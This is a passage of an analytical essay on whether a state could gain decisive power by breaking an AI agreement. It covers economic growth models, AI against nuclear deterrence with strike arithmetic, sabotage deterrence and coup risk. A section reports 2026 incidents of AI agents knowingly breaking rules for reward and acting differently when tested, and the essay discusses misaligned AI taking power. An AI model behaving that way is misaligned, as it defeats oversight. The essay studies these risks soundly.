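The model also leaves out politics. The two sides have no allies, and neither can sabotage or attack the other. A real government that watched its rival become five times as rich would try many things that the model doesn't include.

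The leader in the model also starts ahead or level in technology, deployment and hardware. In reality, China and the United States may each lead in some of these. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece, agrees with Ding that spreading AI through industry is important, but argues that China is probably ahead in this. China installs 54% of the world's industrial robots and builds more new electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined.

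The flywheel can favour either country. With RAND's flywheel numbers and plentiful hardware, the eventual winner is the side with the larger combined advantage in technology and labour per person, counting AI as labour. If one country's technology is 20% better but its rival has 30% more labour per person, the rival wins. A state could therefore break an agreement, build the best AI in the world and start a process that made its rival dominant.

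### Could one country outgrow all the others?

RAND's model contains only two economies. Tom Davidson considers the whole world in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. He asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

Under ordinary exponential growth it couldn't, because countries that grow at the same rate stay the same size relative to each other. But Davidson thinks AGI may make growth accelerate. An economy could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. A larger economy would be further along this path and would therefore grow faster. His illustration is the equation

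Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Output in this equation becomes infinite at a finite date, which comes sooner for a larger economy. Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another. The larger country has 3 times the smaller one's output halfway to its own date, 11 times at 90% of the way, and 101 times at 99%. Real growth would hit physical limits long before output became infinite, and Davidson concedes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

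Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to outgrow the others alone, they could trade with each other and grow faster as a bloc three times its size. So a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (Multiplying its present share by eight would give an impossible 200%, but multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight gives a share of 73%.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

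No country can make everything it needs. Without the Dutch company ASML, the United States would have to rediscover how to make the machines that the chip industry depends on. Davidson thinks that if growth was so fast that a leader could recover within weeks, it might accept a steep temporary fall in output or separate its economy gradually.

He is right to worry most about imitation. Followers can take apart any robot or phone the leader sells, and the leader's companies would want to sell to foreigners. If American AI were brilliant at designing robots, German firms would pay for its help and build the robots in German factories. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so most of the new technology could end up there too. The US government could forbid such sales, but this would cost American companies a lot of money and conflict with American values.

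Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He can imagine an American-led bloc doing this to authoritarian countries, or a small group doing it after seizing power. One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thinks he overestimates how much rivals could catch up by imitation. The commenter argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human employees would know the secrets and human spies couldn't get jobs there. Even a small nation with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. This may be right about laboratory secrets, but rivals could still buy the leader's robots and take them apart to see how they work.

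A lead won in this way could still be temporary, because the others would catch up once the leader ran out of new technology to discover. Davidson thinks the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming most of the solar system's energy and materials first. Nobody knows whether a country with 60% of the world's economy could take 90% of those resources, and Davidson doesn't try to settle the question.

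### Would wealth bring power?

Neither RAND's model nor Davidson's essay shows how a rich country would control a poorer one. Davidson deliberately sets military intervention aside, and Sytsma leaves open whether a DEA would bring political or military dominance. The leader would still be in a formidable position, because with equal populations and a hundredfold advantage, it could spend as much on weapons as the follower's entire economy produces, using 1% of its own income.

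*Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI arrives. In the economic models, being ahead can only help, but RAND's assumptions suggest one way it could hurt. If AI replaces all human labour, people's incomes depend entirely on what they own and what the government gives them. A state could have the fastest-growing economy in history and a population with no wages, which would be a risky base for dominating other countries. It could also lose allies by shutting them out of its technology.

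Furman thinks that having the best AI matters a lot for cybersecurity and military espionage, and much less for the rest of the economy. In Sweet's interview, he compares AI developers to engineers who keep building faster cars. A racing driver cares whether a car can do 400 or 500 miles an hour, but most people don't need more than 100. If he is right, a breach might quickly bring an advantage in spying while the economic gain stayed small.

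### A prize that takes ten years to arrive

A state is more likely to break an agreement suddenly for a prize it can seize quickly. In the repeated game from earlier, restraint was worth 60, and a prize of 200 that came soon after the breach justified cheating if the chance of winning it was above 21%. If the cheating state instead has to race for ten years before it gets the prize, the breach is worth only about 49, even if victory is certain. To justify a breach after that delay, the prize would have to be worth 286 if success were certain, and 684 if the chance of success were 40%.

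These numbers exaggerate the effect, because a real leader would grow richer during the decade. They are also calculated for an impatient government, one that values a payoff next year about 19% less than the same payoff today. If it values next year's payoff only 4% less, and the prize still brings the same amount per period, the delay raises the necessary chance of success only from 22% to 32%. So a slow prize might tempt a ruling party that expects to be in power for decades, but would hardly tempt a president with two years left in office.

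The speed of the change also affects the rival. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a paper that applies to AI a contrast much like Powell's between gradual and sudden shifts in power. Most of RAND's hundredfold gaps fall between the two, because they take years to open but the widening speeds up and becomes harder to stop.

Slow cheating is better suited to building an economic lead than a sudden breach is. A government could build slightly more computing capacity than it declares or train its models slightly beyond the limit. No single violation would be worth ending the agreement over, and the rival might not be able to prove any of them.

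The kind of economy AI creates determines how long a country would have to cheat to stay ahead. In RAND's scaling wall scenario, if cheating added about 5% a year to the leader's technology, its income per person would rise to about 36% above the rival's and stay there until the cheating stopped, then fall back. The leader would have to keep cheating to keep the benefit, which would give inspectors years to catch it. In the flywheel scenario, a short period of cheating could start a lead that kept growing after the cheating ended.

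The agreement might allow some of this growth. A treaty that limited only the training of more powerful models would let each side deploy permitted models as widely as it liked and spend the income on more data centres. If the permitted models were good enough to start RAND's hardware loop, a state could build a DEA without hiding anything from inspectors.

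## Could an AI lead overcome nuclear deterrence?

A state that became a hundred times as rich as its rival could still lose its biggest cities within an hour if the rival had nuclear weapons. A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China.

James Fearon, whose explanation of why bargaining fails came up earlier, thinks AI is unlikely to change this. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army.

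North Korea is his main example. It has about 7% of the population of the United States and, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), about 60 nuclear warheads. The United States hasn't been able to make it give up those weapons and can't safely invade. The example doesn't isolate the effect of nuclear weapons, because North Korea could also do terrible damage to Seoul with conventional missiles.

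Second-strike capability is the hardest obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) because it depends so little on keeping up with the leader. A state with a large enough lead can stay ahead even as rivals copy it, and a rich enough state can build a larger army than its rival. But the rival can still retaliate if a few of its weapons survive a first strike and reach their targets, which doesn't require good AI or a large economy.

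Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* and in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. They see three ways to take away a rival's second strike: destroy all its weapons before it can use them, cut the communications that carry the order to launch, or shoot down whatever it launches.

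Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. In a 2025 commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Goldstein and Salib agree that a state able to do this could demand tribute from other countries or annex large parts of the world, but they aren't sure that anyone will be able to do it.

### The case that deterrence could fall

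The most detailed argument that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent comes from Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, considers a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. He lists six things the attacker would have to do at the same time:

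1. Stop the rival from launching on warning, which means firing its missiles while the attacker's are still in the air.
2. Find and destroy every missile submarine at sea.
3. Find and destroy the mobile launchers that Russia and China can drive around the country.
4. Destroy all the missile silos, whose positions are known but which need almost a direct hit.
5. Shoot down any missiles that survive.
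6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, the deep reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all.

These requirements can partly substitute for one another. An attacker with good missile defence can afford to miss some of the rival's weapons.

Pimpale argues that cost, not physics, has kept a counterforce strike out of reach. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design, integration and paperwork that make military hardware expensive. The AI leader could then afford enough satellites and underwater drones to watch the rival's forces, and enough interceptors to stop any missiles the strike missed. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands. Pimpale thinks governments have been willing to start wars on that scale.

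In a longer version of his argument, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he assumes AI that can do most routine office work and programming, rather than superintelligence. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt such a strike, and estimates that preparing it would take two to five years once one of them had a sufficient AI lead.

### How cheap would an interceptor have to be?

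Pimpale's central idea is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends to add a weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. In his illustration, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. The defender then loses any spending contest, because it must spend ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would be reversed.

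That example needs a hundredfold saving, but Pimpale's article predicts only about a tenfold saving, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

Interceptors also miss, and missiles can release decoys. Pimpale puts the accuracy of today's American interceptors at 55%, so a defender needs to fire four at a target for a 96% chance of hitting it, if their misses are independent. If each missile also releases ten decoys that nobody can tell from the warhead, the defender needs 44 interceptors per missile, four for each of the 11 objects.

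| Price of one interceptor | One per missile | Four per missile | Four per object, with ten decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $40 million | $440 million |
| $1 million | $1 million | $4 million | $44 million |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $4.4 million |

Even at $100,000 each, the interceptors needed to stop a $1 million missile would cost more than four times as much as the missile if its decoys worked. The leader would therefore need AI that could both recognise decoys and build interceptors cheaply. Winter-Levy points out that rivals have strong reasons to hide or falsify the test data that an AI would use to learn to recognise decoys.

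The savings are uncertain. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend between 49% and 69% of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For costs to fall tenfold, AI would also have to eliminate roughly 70% to 80% of what they spend on making and launching their products. Pimpale argues that parts would become cheaper too. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, though its physical components may cost only a few thousand.

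However, a rich state might be able to build enough interceptors even without a favourable ratio, and this is where a large economic lead would help most. Pimpale's longer article describes a hypothetical system of about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each and $100 billion at $1 million each. A superpower could pay $100 billion over several years, so cutting the price of each interceptor tenfold might be enough, provided the rival couldn't afford many more missiles.

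Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. If the rival copied the leader's AI within seven months, its missiles and decoys would get cheaper as well.

### What the rival could do about it

A state that feared for its deterrent would start protecting it while its rival was still developing the means to threaten it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe a contest of move and countermove that has gone on since the early Cold War. Many countermoves are cheap and need no advanced AI. A state can build fake launchers, hang netting over roads or move its real launchers more often. AI could also help with deception. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine, and concludes that any decisive lead in either hiding or finding weapons may be short-lived.

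Fearon adds that nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs into the other country in advance or send them by sea. American missile defence seems to be one reason Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. These alternatives would preserve deterrence, but a world with bombs hidden in foreign cities would be much more dangerous than today's.

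Physics also helps the side that hides. Seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation, so radar can't detect a submerged submarine directly. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. AI can find a faint pattern in data, but it can't recover information that no sensor collected. Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private. However intelligent an AI is, it can't know the result before the general gives the order.

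These limits make a strike harder but don't rule it out. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Winter-Levy accepts that submarines could become similarly vulnerable again, but he cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

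The dispute therefore depends on speed. Pimpale thinks the leader's better AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent another. But two to five years is much longer than a seven-month lead. Unless AI-driven research widened the gap, the rival would have AI as capable as the leader's was at the start of the project before the leader had finished building anything.

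Large military projects also tend to run late. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, report that Sentinel, the next American land-based missile, is at least four years behind schedule and about 81% over its original cost. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late. Pimpale expects AI to do much of the planning and engineering that went wrong in these projects, which weakens the delays as evidence against him. But factories, launches and trials would still take time.

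A rival might not notice if the leader became much better at analysing the pictures and signals it already collected, whereas it would probably notice a hundred thousand new satellites. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry more about the improved analysis, particularly in a fast takeoff, because the rival wouldn't know that its launchers had become easier to find. A state that had secretly broken an AI agreement could improve its analysis in this way without building anything visible.

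### A plan nobody can rehearse

A government can't test an attack that destroys another country's entire nuclear arsenal, even if it can test individual parts such as satellites and interceptors. Thousands of steps would have to work together the first time, against an enemy trying to make them fail. The country with the AI lead could simulate the attack, but the simulation would rest on guesses about what the enemy had hidden. A trial run against the enemy's real command network might look like the start of a war.

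Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe the claim and then risk the country on it. Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that many leaders would take that risk.

Fearon makes a similar argument about probabilities. If an AI predicts the weather every day, people can check how often it is right. But there is no record of disarming strikes, so nobody could tell whether an AI's estimate of a 99% chance of success was reliable. This uncertainty should deter a cautious government, but it is less likely to deter a reckless one, or a leader who trusts the AI because it has so often been right about other things.

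### Six hundred warheads

Arithmetic shows why a small chance of error matters so much. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that at the start of 2026 China had 620 warheads in its military stockpile, the United States 3,700 and Russia 4,400. Take 600 as a round number, and suppose the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each warhead, independently of the others. On average six survive. The chance that none survives is

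0.99^600 ≈ 0.002, or about 0.2%

The attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9% per warhead to have an even chance of destroying all 600. Against Russia's 4,400, the same rate would leave more than four warheads surviving on average and give only about a 1% chance of destroying them all.

Missile defence changes the result considerably. This table assumes that the rival launches every surviving warhead and that each interception is also independent.

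| Warheads destroyed before launch | Survivors intercepted | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99% | 50% | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 6 | 0.2% |

So an attacker doesn't need a perfect strike or a perfect defence. A 99% effective strike combined with a 99% effective defence would succeed most of the time, which is why Pimpale considers missile defence the part that makes the plan possible.

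The United States now has 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles. If six missiles survived, each with one warhead and no decoys, it could fire seven interceptors at each. If each interceptor had a 55% chance of hitting, independent of the others, the chance of stopping all six missiles would be about 98%. But if each missile also carried ten convincing decoys, the 44 interceptors would face 66 targets. Winter-Levy reports discussion in the United States of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

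The assumption that warheads survive independently of each other is also wrong, in ways that could help or hurt the attacker. A submarine carries many warheads, which survive or sink together. If the 600 warheads were in 100 groups of six, and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each group, six warheads would still survive on average, but the chance that none survived would rise from 0.2% to 37%. This matters for China, which Kristensen and Korda believe keeps most of its warheads in storage, separate from their launchers.

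A failure of command could have an even larger effect. If a cyberattack had a 50% chance of preventing anyone from ordering a launch, the attacker would have at least a 50% chance of escaping retaliation, however many warheads survived. Nuclear states have prepared for this. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Fearon also expects a cyberattack's effects to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy its rival's weapons or overthrow its government before the rival restored communications.

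The attacker can suffer a common failure too. Suppose its plan has a 99.9% chance of destroying each warhead, but there is a 5% chance that the plan rests on a mistake, such as a type of decoy the AI can't recognise, that lets half the arsenal survive. The average number of surviving warheads then rises from 0.6 to about 16, mostly because of the rare case in which 300 survive.

The number of surviving warheads an attacker would tolerate is a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think the difference between many retaliatory strikes and a few hardly matters, since even a few would be a catastrophe. American policy, however, has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Even if an attacker would tolerate two surviving warheads, the chance that no more than two survive is only about 6% in the example with no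 missile defence.

World domination would require more than disarming one rival. Pimpale defines a DSA in this context as the ability to disable all other states' arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. A Chinese attack on the United States might bring retaliation from Britain and France, and an American attack on China would leave Russia with thousands of warheads and a strong reason to put them on alert.

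### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The American nuclear monopoly is the closest thing to a test of what the sole owner of a revolutionary technology can obtain. The United States had few bombs at first. According to declassified stockpile figures, it had two at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. The early bombs were stored unassembled, and a crew needed about two days to put one together.

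US Secretary of State James Byrnes expected the atomic bomb to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with when the foreign ministers of the wartime allies met in London in September 1945. The Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded nothing important, and the meeting ended without agreement.

In 1946 the United States proposed a nuclear restraint agreement, the Baruch Plan. An international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, with inspections and with penalties that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the plan would have stopped its programme while the Americans kept their knowledge of how to build a bomb.

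The monopoly also didn't prevent communist governments from taking full control of eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia in February 1948. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but he kept up the blockade for almost 11 months. The Western powers held the city by flying in supplies. The bomb may have discouraged him from going further, though historians disagree about how much it mattered.

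American planners doubted they could win quickly even if they used the bomb. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon examined a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% and kill up to 2.7 million people, but wouldn't by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

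Winter-Levy emphasises American leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons more than their shortage of bombs. They didn't think the public would accept an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they didn't want to start another world war. Both explanations are probably right, but they lead to different conclusions about AI. If the Americans held back mainly because they had too few bombs, a stronger monopoly might have gained them much more. If they held back because of their values, a less scrupulous government might have acted differently.

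The monopoly is therefore good evidence that having a revolutionary weapon first doesn't automatically bring a DSA. It is weaker evidence about a state that could destroy an enemy's whole arsenal in an hour, because the United States couldn't have done that to the Soviet army in 1947. The 1950s may be a closer comparison. According to Pimpale, the United States briefly had nuclear primacy then, meaning it could have disarmed the Soviet Union without suffering serious retaliation. It still didn't attack, or push the Soviet Union out of eastern Europe.

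The end of an AI monopoly might also be harder to detect than the end of the nuclear one. Aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test, and even then some senior officials refused to believe it, according to the Modern War Institute article. Air sampling could not detect a rival's first superintelligence, so a leader might think it still had a monopoly after losing it. That mistake would be particularly dangerous if the leader was planning a strike.

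### Could a state win without disarming its rival?

An AI leader might try to coerce a rival without attacking its nuclear weapons, for instance by threatening to shut down its power grids and banks. But nuclear deterrence also covers such threats if they are serious enough, because a government facing ruin can threaten nuclear war whatever the cause. Winter-Levy says states have a very mixed record, at best, of coercing nuclear-armed opponents with sanctions, cyberattacks or propaganda. He notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power and still can't make it do much. AI could make these tools far more powerful, so the record isn't conclusive.

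Political subversion is harder to deter, because the target might not know who was responsible or even that it was happening. The Soviet Union had the world's largest nuclear arsenal when it broke up in 1991, but the weapons were useless against its economic failures and its republics' wish to leave. A state with very persuasive AI might hope to cause a similar collapse. But it would have trouble controlling what came next. Russia inherited the Soviet weapons, and the United States never gained the power to dictate to it.

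Fearon admits that he has no answer if AI can brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He finds it fanciful that AI could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects more distrust and division instead. His view is plausible for mass propaganda, since people who hear many conflicting messages tend to trust none of them. It is less convincing for a small group of officials, whom an AI could study individually. The risk to leaders may be the most serious gap in the argument that nuclear weapons would stop a country that leads in AI, but nobody has shown that AI can take over a government this way.

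A state leading in AI could also avoid challenging nuclear powers directly and dominate everyone else. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and some of the others have no nuclear-armed ally. With much better drones and targeting, the leading state might quickly defeat such countries, or seize territory that a nuclear power wouldn't risk nuclear war over. Fearon compares this with Azerbaijan's use of drones to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. The resulting empire could be enormous, but its ruler would still have to bargain with the United States, Russia or China.

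### Bargaining power and a decisive advantage

Fearon describes conflict before nuclear weapons as a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by showing how much risk of nuclear war it will accept. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

An AI lead could still help in such an auction. The leading state could accept a higher risk if better missile defence would spare it some of the damage. Pimpale thinks a state with nuclear primacy would have enormous leverage even if it never used a nuclear weapon, because it could credibly threaten to win almost any war.

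A rough calculation shows how much bargaining power can grow without becoming a DSA. Suppose each government will accept a risk of nuclear war equal to the value of what it wants divided by the value of what it would lose in the war. Using arbitrary numbers, suppose the rival would lose 100 and values a disputed island at 2 and its own independence at 50. The leader values the island at 1 and control over the rival at 5.

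| What they are fighting over | Risk the rival accepts | Risk the leader accepts if it would lose 100 | If it would lose 20 | If it would lose 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The island | 2% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| The rival's independence | 50% | 5% | 25% | 100% |

With no defence, the leader loses both contests. If AI cut the leader's expected losses by 80%, the leader would win the island but still couldn't take away the rival's independence. That would take a cut of more than 90%, and at 95% the leader would accept any risk. Most of AI's plausible effects on the nuclear balance fall in the middle of this range, where a state could bully its rival over Taiwan or trade but couldn't rule it.

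The calculation also assumes that both governments know how much damage the leader would suffer. If the leader thought it would lose 5 and the rival thought the leader would lose 100, neither would give way, and the auction could end in the war both were threatening.

States could therefore come to fear a disarming strike long before any rival is able to carry one out. Pimpale expects states that doubt their deterrent to build more weapons and rely more on launching at the first warning. New START, the last treaty limiting the size of the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. Fearon likewise thinks a war is more likely to begin through mutual fear than through a planned attack.

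Pimpale suggests a treaty that caps interceptors, satellites or the computing power used for military research, but doubts that the leading state would sign one that benefited only its rival. Two states would have a better reason to sign if they did not yet know which of them would lead.

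## Would the prize still be worth taking once its risks are counted?

Suppose AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), even over a nuclear-armed rival. A state that broke an agreement to get it might still lose control of the AI or provoke an attack, or the people running the system might take over its government. Each of these risks makes breaking the agreement less attractive.

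Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, base their case against racing on these three dangers. They take the assumption that superintelligence would be decisive from people who want to race, without arguing for it themselves. They also assume that governments understand what is at stake and care most about survival. They then try to show that anyone who accepts both assumptions should fear a race.

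### How a risk of catastrophe changes the sums

In the repeated game from earlier, a prize of 200 justified a breach if the chance of winning it was above 21%. Suppose that a state that gets the decisive AI has a 20% chance of ending up with a catastrophe valued at −200 instead of the prize. Getting the AI is then worth only 120 on average, and the chance of getting it has to be above 38% to justify a breach.

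| Chance of catastrophe once the state has the AI | Chance of getting the AI needed for a breach to pay, if catastrophe is worth −200 | If catastrophe is worth −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 21% |
| 5% | 24% | 32% |
| 10% | 27% | 63% |
| 20% | 38% | A breach never pays |
| 30% | 63% | A breach never pays |
| 40% | A breach never pays | A breach never pays |

Whether a breach is worth the risk depends heavily on how bad the government thinks a catastrophe would be. If it considers human extinction as bad as victory is good, it might accept a 30% risk. If it considers extinction five times as bad, a 20% risk is enough to rule out a breach even when success is certain.

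These figures set a low bar for breaching because they assume that only a successful breach is dangerous. If every breach carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, including those that led only to an ordinary race, a state would need a 57% chance of winning, given that catastrophe was avoided, for a breach to be worthwhile.

### Could the state control what it built?

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a state is to lose control of a superintelligence, but they argue that the risk is higher if the AI is decisive. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it. An AI is also more likely to be decisive if it improves extremely fast, which leaves less time to work out how to control it. If AI research ran at ten times its old speed, AI would make five years' worth of progress during a six-month safety study.

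AI could speed up safety research as well, and some companies plan to rely on this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. A race also encourages developers to move people and computing power out of safety research. Much safety research consists of tests that show when a system is dangerous, and these are of little use to a developer that can't stop without losing the race.

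Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks the United States should build a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it by slowing down to make its AI safe. This could work for a leader that knew how far ahead it was and was willing to stop. It would work less well for a state secretly breaking an agreement, because every month it spends on safety gives its rival another month to discover the breach.

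Technical control would also leave other dangers in place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take power.
- People use obedient AI to take power.
- A state starts a preventive war.
- Many smaller disruptions add up until society breaks down.
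- People gradually hand over power to AI systems because competition leaves them little choice.

Making AI do what its developers intend removes only the first danger. It might even make the second worse, because AI that reliably obeys its owner is more useful to a would-be dictator.

### What happened in 2026

In August 2026, METR and OpenAI each published a report on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite both, along with an incident report from the British government's AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They add that leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result.

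These incidents show that one of the world's leading developers couldn't always keep its agents within the limits it had set. They don't show how likely a catastrophe is, since none of the systems was superintelligent and nobody lost control of them permanently. A state secretly breaking an agreement couldn't invite outside investigators such as METR, and if it expected a DSA within months, it would find it hard to pause and fix problems like these.

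### Would the rival try to stop it?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any state trying to dominate the others through AI would have to expect them to disable its project before it succeeds, by covert sabotage, open cyberattack or, as a last resort, force. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM) and model it on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the major powers are already in roughly this position.

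In the repeated game, sabotage lowers the chance of winning the prize. If rivals could stop half of all attempts, a state facing the 20% risk of catastrophe would need a 76% chance of success before sabotage, up from 38%. A state that believed this would rarely find a breach worthwhile, but a state might doubt it for several reasons.

Sabotage may only delay a project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips don't depend on any particular data centre, so destroying one wouldn't stop progress for good. But a delay could be enough, since setting the leader back seven months would cancel a seven-month lead. The saboteur might have to do this again whenever the leader pulled ahead.

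The rival also has to act in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2023 that the parties to a treaty should be willing to bomb an illegal data centre. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that this proposal and MAIM both assume states can detect some level of AI progress and interrupt it before anyone builds AI smarter than people. The rival may have time if automated research takes 18 months to speed up progress tenfold, but probably won't if it takes a few weeks, especially if the gains come from algorithms that satellites can't detect.

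Better security could make deterrence more dangerous. If the leader's AI systems protected its data centres against hackers and saboteurs, its rival could threaten the data centres only with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that the rival might then attack the wrong one and risk nuclear war. They also note that deterrence works only if every government involved believes in it. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction won't expect anybody to attack over it.

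Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI deterrence isn't like nuclear deterrence. They also doubt that one state could gain a dominant lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that fully automated research could turn a short lead into a long one. It adds that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. That is a good reason to expect rivals to want to stop a breakthrough, but it doesn't show that they would be able to.

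### When would a rival go to war?

Katzke and Futerman think that if a state races for superintelligence, its rivals will keep up if they can steal its work and may attack if they can't. The state avoids both outcomes only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know how far it has got, or think they can win the race themselves.

A state that broke an agreement might still keep its lead in AI. A rival with few chips might steal the model and still fall behind, and a rival that couldn't steal it might not dare to attack. Katzke and Futerman also think that nobody could keep such a project secret, because it would need enormous data centres. But many agreements would allow states to own enormous data centres, so a state that cheated would have to hide only what some of its data centres were computing.

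Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Policymakers may not take superintelligence seriously, and an attack might not end the programme. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk if its rival's AI was visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also fear that an AI race could make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

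Powell's condition for preventive war helps to explain why a limited attack is the main danger. If AI were about to raise a rival's chance of winning a war by 50 percentage points, a state would fight only if war would destroy less than a third of what was at stake. An all-out nuclear war would destroy far more than that. But suppose a strike on a few data centres had a 10% chance of escalating into a war that destroyed everything. The expected loss would be only 10% of what was at stake, and on a rough reading of Powell's formula, the strike would be worthwhile if the rival's chance of winning were about to rise by more than about 11 points.

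Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that fell behind in AI regularly attacked the leader. But the players knew the game was about a technology that would transform the world, and a real government might not realise this until it was too late.

### Who would hold the power at home?

An AI that gave a country a decisive strategic advantage over other countries would also give whoever controlled it an advantage over everyone at home. Katzke and Futerman point out that a company, a project leader or part of the security services might control the AI, and that this would make a coup much easier to carry out. Soldiers can refuse illegal orders, but an AI army would do so only if its developers had built it to, and developers working in secret and in a hurry might not. A democracy that raced to protect itself from a foreign dictatorship could therefore become a dictatorship itself.

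Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a coup that leaves the country as a whole with nothing. The prize then falls from 120 to 100, and the chance of success needed to justify a breach rises from 38% to 47%.

But the people who decide whether to break the agreement may expect to end up in charge. For them, the risk to everyone else's freedom could be part of the attraction. A dictator might worry more, because the officials running the AI could use it to remove him.

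### Does whatever makes AI decisive also make it dangerous?

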